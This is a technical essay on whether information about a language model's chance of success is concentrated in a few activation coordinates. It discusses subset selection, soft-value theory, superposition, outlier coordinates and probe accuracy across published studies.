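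Kafashan and colleagues tested for correlated noise directly. They recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes, then shuffled the order of each stimulus's repetitions separately for every neuron. This preserves each neuron's responses but removes the noise the neurons share. Information about the stimulus grew more slowly than the number of neurons in the original recordings, but in proportion to it after the shuffle. Most neurons carried some of this information, yet the researchers estimate that a small fraction of the region's neurons would supply 95% of it.

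Researchers could shuffle activations in the same way, by mixing each coordinate's values among the problems the model solved and, separately, among those it failed. This would raise the AUC of 36 coordinates from 0.79 to 0.99 in the redundant code but leave it unchanged in the spread code.

Researchers dispute whether information in the mouse visual cortex has a ceiling. Moosavi and colleagues analyzed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons per mouse and concluded that information keeps growing, in one mouse roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. They object that a good fit of the saturating formula to limited data can't establish a ceiling, and they show that restricting the analysis to a few leading dimensions can produce a false plateau. An activation has a fixed width, so its infinite limit doesn't matter, but the growth they report illustrates that redundancy comes in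 degrees. If squared separation grew as the square root of the number of coordinates, and all 3,584 coordinates gave an AUC of 0.80, a random 36 would give about 0.60, well above the spread code and well below the redundant one.

Correlated noise also explains how rotation can produce either code. In the spread code, the informative direction has the same variance as every other direction. In the redundant code, the direction that weights all coordinates equally has a variance of 3,588 within each group, compared with 4 for any perpendicular direction, so a few random coordinates easily pick it up. This fits Nanda and colleagues' observation that, when $k$ is large enough, $k$ random coordinates do about as well as the $k$ directions of greatest variance.

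### Searching for the best subset

All of this assumes that the researcher can find the best 36 coordinates. How useful a coordinate is depends on which others are in the set, as with A and B, so scoring the coordinates separately doesn't guarantee the best combination. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of coordinates.

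Most researchers still use approximations, but exact search has improved. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) recounts that statisticians long thought exact search was hopeless beyond thirty-odd variables, until newer optimization software made it feasible for linear problems with hundreds or even thousands.

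The selection method that needs the least computation ranks coordinates one at a time, for example by the difference between their means for successes and failures. It would discard B immediately, and it fails completely on parity. If $R$ is the exclusive-or of two coordinates and the other 3,582 are pure noise, the right pair predicts $R$ perfectly, but each member alone has a mean difference of zero, an AUC of 0.5 and no mutual information with $R$. In a finite sample their ranks are therefore random, and the probability that both are in the top 36 is about 1 in 10,000. Checking every pair would find them in at most 6.4 million trials, but a parity of three coordinates has 7.7 billion possible combinations.

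Greedy forward selection starts with no coordinates and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the predictor. Choosing 36 this way takes about 128,000 fits. It would pick A and then B, because adding B improves the predictor once A is in the set. On the two-coordinate parity, its first choice is still arbitrary, even with a nonlinear predictor, because neither coordinate helps alone. If it happens to add one of the pair, it will add the other next, so it has about a 2% chance of finding both within 36 steps. Backward elimination, which starts with every coordinate and repeatedly drops the least useful one, would keep both if the initial predictor had learned the interaction.

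In *Submodular meets Spectral*, Das and Kempe (2011) give a performance guarantee for greedy selection with linear predictors. Their submodularity ratio, $\gamma$, is the sum of what variables add individually divided by what they add together, in the worst case. Greedy selection explains at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the variance explained by the best subset of the same size. If variables never add more together than the sum of what they add individually, $\gamma$ is at least 1 and the guarantee is at least 63%. With balanced outcomes, A and B separately explain 20% and 0% of the variance in $R$, but together they explain 57%, so $\gamma$ is at most 0.35 and the guarantee is at most 30%. For parity, with information in place of variance, $\gamma$ and the guarantee are both zero. These are worst-case bounds, and Das and Kempe found that greedy methods often do much better, even when variables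 are highly correlated.

An L1 penalty builds the selection into training. The researcher minimizes the prediction error plus a multiple of the summed sizes of the weights,

$$\text{error}(w) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

which drives many weights to exactly zero. For a linear predictor this is easy to solve, though the researcher has to adjust $\lambda$ until the desired number of coordinates is left.

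The L1 method can also predict better than an exact search (best subset selection), which fits the noise more closely. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, the L1 method generally predicted better when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and best subset selection did when the signal was strong. An AUC of 0.80 with balanced outcomes corresponds to a signal with about a third of the variance of the noise, which is weak by their standards. Failing to find the mathematically best 36 may therefore do a reward probe little harm, and could even improve its predictions on new problems.

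Weight ranking trains one probe on all the coordinates and keeps those with the largest weights. Xu and colleagues rank each coordinate by the sum of the absolute weights connecting it to their probe's hidden layer. Weight ranking would keep B, whose weight in the best linear probe is nine-tenths the size of A's. But a weight measures how useful a coordinate is alongside all the others, and B is useless if A is not in the final set. Weight ranking can also miss a strong signal that is repeated. If a hundred coordinates hold copies of the signal, the probe may give each a hundredth of the weight, and all of them may rank below a single weak coordinate. Weights also depend on units, because a coordinate with values ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so Guyon and Elisseeff recommend normalizing the variables.

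A poor ranking of coordinates can make a concentrated code look spread out, and the choice of probe can also distort the result. Antverg and Belinkov found this when they predicted grammatical attributes of words from the 768 coordinates in a layer of a multilingual language model. They gave two kinds of probe the same sets of coordinates, chosen by each of three ranking methods, by the same rankings in reverse, and at random. In some cases, one probe with random or deliberately bad coordinates beat the other probe with its own best coordinates. Comparing chosen with random coordinates is therefore meaningful only if both use the same kind of probe, trained afresh on each set. If a probe loses most of its inputs without retraining, its weights are still tuned to the missing ones, so its AUC is only a lower bound on what the remaining coordinates can achieve.

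## Why training might concentrate the information

The Bayesian argument is consistent with concentrated, spread and redundant codes, so any reason to expect a concentrated code has to come from training. Xu and colleagues suggest a reason in two steps, both of which have gaps. The first is that a capable model would represent value because value is built into the choice of tokens. The second is that value would occupy few coordinates because it is important and present throughout reasoning.

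### From a good policy to a value estimate

The first step uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Here a policy (the model's rule for choosing the next token) earns the reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and a temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. As Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, show, the best policy $\pi^*$ under this objective satisfies

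$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the total that the best policy expects from state $s$, including future bonuses, and the soft value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total it expects after choosing token $a$ in that state. Xu and colleagues infer that a sufficiently capable policy "may implicitly encode value-related information".

Adding token $a$ to the text $s$ always produces the same next state $s'$. If there is no discounting and the only reward comes at the end, $Q^*(s,a)$ equals $V^*(s')$ at every token but the last, so

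$$V^*(s') - V^*(s) = \tau \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The policy therefore determines how soft value changes along a response. A log-probability is never positive, so soft value can't rise during a response, even when a token turns a doubtful attempt into a certain success. This is because $V^*$ includes the bonus for tokens still to come, and that bonus shrinks as the model writes. The bonus can exceed the reward. If the remaining 500 tokens have an average entropy of 0.3 nats and $\tau$ is 0.01, the bonus is 1.5, while the reward for a right answer is 1.

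Another version of the objective, common in training language models, replaces the bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the corresponding equation, which without intermediate rewards is

$$V^*(s') - V^*(s) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Soft value now rises at tokens that are more probable under the optimal policy than under the reference. If a token's probability is 0.6 under the optimal policy and 0.3 under the reference, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the value rises by 0.35.

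Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on pairs of better and worse summaries using direct preference optimization. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and made the salary and the position wrong. The log-ratios changed mostly at the altered tokens. This is a single qualitative example, and it compares the output probabilities of two models, so it doesn't show where in the activation the information lies.

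Neither equation determines the value at the prompt. Suppose a grader marks every answer to one prompt right and every answer to another prompt wrong. With the penalty version, the optimal policy on both prompts is the reference policy, because no answer scores higher than any other answer to the same prompt, but the values are 1 and 0. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to all of a model's logits (its raw scores for the possible next tokens) changes $Q^*$ but not the policy. To choose a token, a model has to compare the continuations, but it doesn't have to estimate how good the best one is.

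Someone with a finished answer and its grade could work backwards to the value at the prompt, but a forecaster has neither. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues compare different problems at the end of the prompt, so they are predicting the quantity that the identity does not determine. The identity is more relevant to their probe for TD errors, which are changes in value.

Training can make the level of a network's outputs meaningful. Nachum and colleagues train one network whose outputs give both the policy and the value, by penalizing any disagreement between those outputs and the rewards the network receives. Standard methods instead get the value from a separate critic network or from several sampled answers per prompt, as Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*.

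The identity is also too general to be evidence that a model represents its chance of being right. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some reward function, including a model with random weights, whose reward function need not be related to correctness.

Another gap is that the identity describes an optimal policy's soft value, while the probe predicts the current model's success rate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this difference. For the penalty version, Brantley and colleagues give a formula for $V^*$ that, with a binary reward, becomes

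$$V^* = \tau \log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\tau}\right)$$

where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. With $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the soft value is 0.72, while the optimal policy would succeed 88% of the time. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, describe the two extremes for an estimate from sampled answers: a very large $\tau$ gives the average reward, and a very small one gives the best reward in the sample. At $\tau = 0.001$, even a problem that the reference model solves once in a hundred attempts has a soft value of 0.995.

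The formula increases with $p$ at every temperature, so soft value at the prompt ranks problems in the same order as the reference model's success rate and has the same AUC as a forecast. The difference between soft value and success rate matters more for TD errors. At $\tau = 0.001$, a paragraph that raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.5 raises soft value by only 0.004. In the version with a randomness bonus, even the ranking at the prompt can change, because longer answers can collect more of the bonus.

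### Superposition and dedicated dimensions

For the step from value to few coordinates, Xu and colleagues rely on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks trained on artificial data. Each input $x$ lists $n$ features. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to reconstruct it:

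$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, as $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only one feature is active, the network reconstructs it perfectly, because $h$ is positive for $x_1$ and negative for $x_2$. The method fails when both are active. For example, if $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, then $h = 0.3$, and the network reconstructs them as 0.3 and 0.

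Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$ and both are equally important. If we ignore the bias $b$, dropping a feature adds $p/3$ to the average loss, while storing both in the same dimension adds $p^2/3$. At $p = 0.01$, the loss from sharing the dimension is a hundred times smaller. But if $x_1$ is active on every input, the features interfere whenever $x_2$ is active, and the loss from sharing is $p/3$, the same as from dropping $x_2$.

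Larger models behaved similarly. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. In another experiment with five features in two dimensions, making one feature more frequent moved the other features' directions away from its own.

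Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found the same effect of frequency in networks with 10,000 equally important features. When there was too little room for all the features, the more frequent ones were more likely to get a direction. But in their main experiment, where all features were equally frequent, directions overlapped at every width they tested. A feature therefore gets its own dimension only if it stands out from the rest.

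Every state has a value, so the value feature is active at every token. If it also matters a great deal for the training loss, the toy model predicts that it will get a direction perpendicular to those of the other features, with little interference from them.

It's less clear that value is important in the toy model's sense, which is weight in the training loss. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token of ordinary text, where there is usually no answer to grade. Value is also correlated with other features, such as the difficulty of the problem. When Elhage and colleagues gave networks correlated pairs of features but too few dimensions to represent them all, the networks stored what each pair had in common and discarded the difference. A language model might likewise store a mixture of difficulty and value.

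Even a dimension reserved for value need not be a coordinate. The toy model's loss depends on $W$ only through the product $W^\top W$, and rotating all the directions together with a rotation matrix $O$ leaves that product unchanged:

$$(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$$

Value could therefore have its own direction and still be spread across many coordinates. Xu and colleagues write that frequent, important features tend to get "dedicated, sparse representations". The toy model supports the claim that these representations are dedicated, but not that they are sparse in the sense of using few coordinates.

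When Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to each entry of the compressed vector $h$, features lined up with the entries, and many entries each represented only one feature. As the features became rarer, more entries responded to several of them. They compare this version to a transformer's MLP neurons, and the version without the extra ReLU to its residual stream. The toy models therefore offer some support for sparse codes among MLP neurons, but not among the residual-stream coordinates that Xu and colleagues study.

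### Why some coordinates are special anyway

Training produces special coordinates in the residual stream. In their 2023 study of a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues counted the coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once on a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them out of 1,280. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates, and values this large would be very unlikely to concentrate in so few of them.

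Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the entries of an activation should too, on average, if features point in random directions. The measured kurtosis of the real activations was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

The heavy tails remained when Elhage and colleagues replaced the normalization layers, which were an obvious possible cause. Normalization layers rescale the activation before each block uses it, and they usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, which treats the axes differently. The replacement had one factor for all coordinates and did not subtract the mean.

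Another possible cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might do better by keeping large features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks that read from and write to it. The heavy tails disappeared from the residual stream but appeared in the rotated coordinates in which the blocks computed. When every read and write had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so the network doesn't need special coordinates, which seem to be a side effect of training.

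The remaining candidate was Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. This makes the direction of a step depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 1). Ordinary gradient descent moves the first weight four times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If the axes were rotated so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move along the gradient, as ordinary gradient descent does whichever axes are used.

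In a LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus tested this explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the special coordinates, at least in a small model trained on children's stories. They do not explain how Adam's updates align features with the coordinates.

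Adam also benefits from the usual axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) found that it trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameters. In the paper's 2024 preprint, rotating all the parameters together slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16%. Other optimizers might not favor any axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) lists gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo, unlike Adam and RMSProp, as treating all rotations alike in networks that multiply two weight matrices together.

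Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes makes it possible for a single coordinate to encode value, but the bias isn't specific to value. A few dozen coordinates with extreme activations are enough to produce high kurtosis, even if value and most other features are spread across all the others. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a rotation of the residual stream and compare selected sets of 36 coordinates in each. If Adam causes a sparse encoding of value, the selected coordinates should lose their advantage in the rotated model, while a probe on the whole activation should do equally well in both models.

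### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

Trained transformers have two kinds of extreme values. An outlier coordinate is far larger than the others on most inputs, while a massive activation occurs only at particular tokens, such as the first token or a punctuation mark.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied outlier coordinates in the last layer of eight models. They ran 50,000 text fragments through each model and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers, in a layer of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

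In most of the models, these outlier coordinates raise the scores of common tokens such as "the". In Pythia-12B, 36 outliers contribute about as much to the scores of the tokens they boost as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. When the researchers set all the coordinates except the outliers to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens across all the fragments, compared with 7,504 normally. The other coordinates can outweigh the outliers when a rarer word fits better. The exceptions were OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, whose predictions barely depended on the outliers.

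Macocco and colleagues link the large values to the weights of the last MLP block and to high weights and biases in the final normalization layer. The outliers appear early in training, but only after the model has learned to predict common words in another way. Most are not outliers in earlier layers. Xu and colleagues removed coordinates in layers 2 to 5 of a 28-layer model, so this account of the last layer may not explain their results.

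Massive activations are rarer and more extreme. Macocco and colleagues report that they are around 1,000 times the average value and that models typically have four or fewer, mostly in the middle layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces their origin to one layer in each model examined. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, and the affected token is the first in the text. The normalization step before the MLP block amplifies this token much more than the others, and the block enlarges it further, to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the other tokens. The residual stream then carries the large values into later layers.

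In the next layer, attention starts to concentrate heavily on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Shi and colleagues found that this token's activation points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, and argue that this makes attention less responsive to context. Masking some of the affected coordinates before attention slightly improved the model's scores on several benchmarks, including MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, where accuracy rose from 37.25% to 37.76%.

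Massive activations are unlikely to encode a value estimate. They are nearly the same for every problem, so they can't carry much information about which ones the model will solve. Xu and colleagues also take their forecast from the last token of the prompt, while the massive activation in Qwen3-4B is at the first.

Outlier coordinates are a more plausible place for reward information to concentrate, because a coordinate can be large on every input and still vary with reward. Suppose one averages 52 among successes and 50 among failures, with a standard deviation of 2. Its separation is 1 and its AUC is 0.76, and dividing both means and the standard deviation by 100 would change neither. Rudman and colleagues reported in 2023 that task labels could be read from a single outlier coordinate. But the same coordinate may also have functions unrelated to reward, and Xu and colleagues describe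 the overlap between their value coordinates and large-magnitude ones as an unresolved confound in their ablations.

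## How well the whole activation predicts success

A researcher needs to know how well a probe predicts success from the whole activation to judge how well one does with 36 coordinates. In principle, the whole activation gives the upper limit on accuracy, but a measured score only estimates that limit. A probe that has the wrong form or overfits its training problems can do worse with every coordinate than a better probe does with a few.

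### Predictions before the first answer token

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe there is on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the activation at the last token of each question, let the model answer at temperature zero (always taking the most probable token), and marked the answer. Their probe is the direction from the average activation of failures to the average activation of successes:

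$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

An activation's score is its position along $w$. Unlike the best direction in the Gaussian case, $w$ ignores how the coordinates vary together. With the earlier coordinates A and B, $w$ would use only A and reach an AUC of 0.76, while the best direction would reach 0.95.

On TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, the six models' AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. Random sampling does not explain why they fell short of 1, because at temperature zero each question always gets the same answer. More training data would not have helped this probe much, since it did as well with 2,560 questions as with 48,540.

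The researchers then applied the TriviaQA direction to other questions without retraining it. It reached 0.73 to 0.88 on naming the country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K word problems.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained logistic regression probes directly on mathematics problems. They tried every layer and each of the last few prompt tokens, chose the best combination on validation problems and tested it once. A problem counted as solved if the most common of five sampled answers was right. On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, the set from which MATH500 comes, the AUC was 0.84 and 0.85 for two Qwen2.5-Math models and 0.84 to 0.86 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, across its three levels of reasoning effort. On GSM8K, the AUCs for the same five set-ups ranged from 0.66 to 0.78.

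The near-chance scores on GSM8K don't mean that the activations lack the information. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction learned from trivia scored 0.60, while a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.78. The two experiments also measured different kinds of success, since the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems.

Further training also changes how well the whole activation predicts success. For 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUC on MATH of 0.77 for the base model, 0.84 for the instruction-tuned version, 0.85 for the mathematics version and 0.74 for a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

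They also report that more reasoning makes success harder to predict, with the AUC for GPT-OSS-20B falling from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. This average gives equal weight to MATH, GSM8K and 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. The AIME problems account for about four-fifths of the fall, but the model solved 28 of them at high effort, so the AUC there depends on only two failures. The AUC on MATH hardly changed. The fall from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 problems from the AMC, an easier competition, is better evidence.

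Lugoloobi and colleagues used forecasts of this quality to send each MATH problem to whichever of five model set-ups had the best predicted trade-off between success and cost. This matched the strongest set-up's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. Perfect forecasts would have given 96% accuracy at 84% lower cost.

### What else could produce a good score

Success can be partly predicted from the question's text, without access to the model. On MATH, question length alone gives an AUC of about 0.70, and word frequencies, weighted so that rare words count for more, give 0.76 to 0.78. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the word-frequency predictor's improvement over guessing is about three-quarters of the probe's. On GSM8K, where the problems are more alike, the better of the two text-based predictors achieves about a third of the probe's improvement. Wording is most predictive on LiveCodeBench, a set of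 programming tasks, where the word-frequency predictor reaches 0.83 to 0.86 for the three weakest models and the probe reaches 0.81 to 0.91.

On TriviaQA, decision trees that used only the question text predicted success better than the probe for all six models, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model to turn each question into 3,072 numbers and trained the trees on those. This is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because the activation contains no more information about success than the text does, so a good enough predictor on the text can always match one on the activation.

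The comparison is more informative when the predictors are transferred to new kinds of questions. On questions about cities, birth years and simple arithmetic, the direction predicted success better than the text predictors did for every model. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects the model's own competence rather than surface features of the question.

Another possible explanation is that the direction tracks familiarity, meaning how often a name appears in training text. Among the birth-year questions that one model answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, while questions it answered with "I don't know" had low scores. A direction that tracked familiarity would produce the same pattern, and it would also fail to predict success on word problems about selling clips to friends. Familiarity helps determine what a model knows,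 but it is not an estimate of success.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether the activation holds information specific to the model, using AMC problems with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results. Their probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did at every level of effort. Yet probes predicted the human ratings themselves more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Some of that gap comes from noise in the success rates, which are based on as few as five answers per problem. A probe could also beat the human ratings by picking up what is hard for language models in general, so training the same probe on a different model's activations would be a stricter control than the human ratings.

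A probe might also predict success by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the model's. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave it sums such as 327 + 471, half of which it got wrong, and recorded the activation at the equals sign. From that activation, probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy and the first digit of the correct sum with over 90%. Most of their error detectors were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

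The probe for the correct sum could have read the two numbers from the activation and added them, but then it should succeed at any layer where the numbers are available. At layer 5 of 26, probes recovered the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct sum became readable only in the deeper layers. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence against a probe that computes the whole sum. They think it more plausible that the probe refines partial, noisy information about the result. The test isn't decisive, because a probe might be able to add the numbers in the form they take at layer 20 but not in the form they take at layer 5.

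An activation can encode the correct answer without encoding an estimate of success. Several of the detectors predict the model's digit and the correct digit separately and report an error if the two differ. The activation then contains the information needed to detect an error, but the researchers' code makes the comparison.

### Value estimates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning puts such forecasts to work. After each answer, training makes that answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, the reward minus a baseline:

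$$A = R - b$$

The value at the prompt, which is the reward the model is expected to earn before it starts answering, is a near-optimal baseline to subtract from the actual reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a right answer counts for 0.1 after the subtraction on a problem the model solves 90% of the time, and for 0.8 on one it solves 20% of the time. This value is often estimated by a critic network about as large as the model.

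In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with a linear probe on the model being trained. For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,123 inputs: the average activation over the last ten prompt tokens, the average over the last ten reasoning tokens, and three measures of the model's uncertainty about its tokens. The probe is trained to predict the success rate of other answers to the same problem, so it has to estimate the value at the prompt rather than score the reasoning it is given.

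On one set of mathematics problems, estimates from the whole activation had a correlation of 0.87 with success rates measured from eight answers per problem. Eight answers measure a success rate imprecisely, so even perfect estimates would reach only 0.89 if the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Across four models and five datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 and was higher than a separately trained critic's in 18 of the 20 cases.

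However, the critic had read only the prompt. When Choi and colleagues gave the probe only prompt activations, its correlation fell to 0.57, below the 0.68 the critic had reached on mathematics with the same model. This comparison is rough, because the full probe scored 0.87 in one of these tests and 0.83 in the other. Reasoning activations alone gave 0.82, and the uncertainty measures alone gave 0.78. Most of the accuracy therefore depends on letting the model start work, and much of it can also be obtained from the model's output probabilities.

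During training, the researchers sampled two answers per problem and used the probe to predict each answer's baseline from the other answer. Predicting the baseline from the same answer that is being scored raises it for answers that look good, which cancels part of their credit. With that approach, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 40.7% instead of 50.1%.

Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 over 17 benchmarks when trained with the probe as the baseline, 57.2 with a full critic, and 56.4 with the other answer's reward of 0 or 1. These gains are weak evidence about the probe's accuracy, because any baseline that is independent of the answer leaves the average update unchanged, and a better one only makes the updates less noisy. The training algorithm used the probe's estimate, so the gains also do not show that Qwen3-4B itself uses it.

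### Judging finished answers

Once an answer is complete, its text determines whether it is correct, so a probe's task is to detect correctness rather than predict it. In the arithmetic experiments, detectors trained on standalone sums were still about 85% accurate on the individual steps of worked GSM8K solutions.

In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) had four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read finished programs. They used the direction to pick the one correct program out of four candidates for the same task, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The task's difficulty can't help identify the correct program, because all four candidates share it.

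The direction's accuracy on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks, was 71% to 77% with the best settings, which average the activation over the whole program. Reading only the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simpler tasks, the last token worked better, giving 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for the average. Accuracy on BigCodeBench also depended on the training data. Averaged over all settings, it was 52% with training pairs from the same benchmark, 35% with pairs from another benchmark and 22% with synthetic tasks.

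Each training pair contains a benchmark's reference solution and a language model's failed attempt, so the two programs differ in style as well as correctness. To remove the difference in style, Ribeiro and colleagues inserted single bugs into the reference solutions. A direction trained on the resulting pairs separated new pairs of the same kind 83% of the time on BigCodeBench, but it chose the right candidate in only 19.6% of the original tasks. They suggest this is because telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different problem from judging independent attempts. The result could also mean that the original direction succeeded partly by detecting style.

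### Position, layer and task

Information also moves between tokens as the model works. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested multiple-choice questions and found that right after the last option, a probe on the middle layers can already identify which option the model will choose. The letter it will write becomes readable only later, next to the answer. Their labels record the model's choice, whether or not it is correct, but a probe for success could also miss its target by reading the wrong token.

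In experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, early layers generally predict success poorly, and scores level off around the middle of the network. The best layer varies with the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 of 80 worked best on trivia questions, and the direction from that layer scored 0.84 on simple arithmetic. Layer 32 would have scored 0.98, but choosing it would have required seeing the arithmetic results first. In the reinforcement-learning probe, the layer hardly mattered, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.83 from layer 1 to layer 35, probably because the uncertainty measures were present at every layer.

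The table lists AUCs for predictions made before the first answer token. For the text-only scores, Lugoloobi and colleagues used word frequencies, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a linear predictor on text embeddings.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | All coordinates | Text only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | MATH | 0.85 | 0.76 | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
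| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.57 | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | MATH | MATH | 0.86 | 0.78 | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.63 | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | Cities | 0.84 | 0.71 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
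| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.58 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |

An AUC of 0.80 from 36 coordinates means little without the full activation's AUC at the same layer and token, on the same problems. It would be lower than the full activation's AUC on MATH but higher on GSM8K. On MATH, it would also be only 0.04 higher than the AUC from counting words.

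## Chosen coordinates against random ones

Comparing chosen coordinates with the same number of random ones helps distinguish a concentrated code from a redundant one. Researchers have made this comparison in image classifiers and, more recently, in language models that answer factual questions. Most of the language-model studies use MLP neurons rather than residual-stream coordinates.

### Random subsets of image models

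Nanda and colleagues found that a classifier using a random subset of a layer's coordinates can be nearly as accurate as one using the whole layer, which they call diffused redundancy. They took image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, kept a random subset of the last layer before the output, and trained a new linear classifier on it for other images. In ResNet50, which has 2,048 coordinates in that layer, a random 20% came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images of ten kinds of object.

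The number of coordinates needed depends heavily on the task. ResNet50 needed about 205 random coordinates to keep 90% of its full accuracy on CIFAR-10, but about 1,640 on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Tasks with more classes generally needed more coordinates, so predicting a right-or-wrong outcome might take fewer than 205. This is only a guess, because success is much harder to read from an activation than the kind of object in a photograph.

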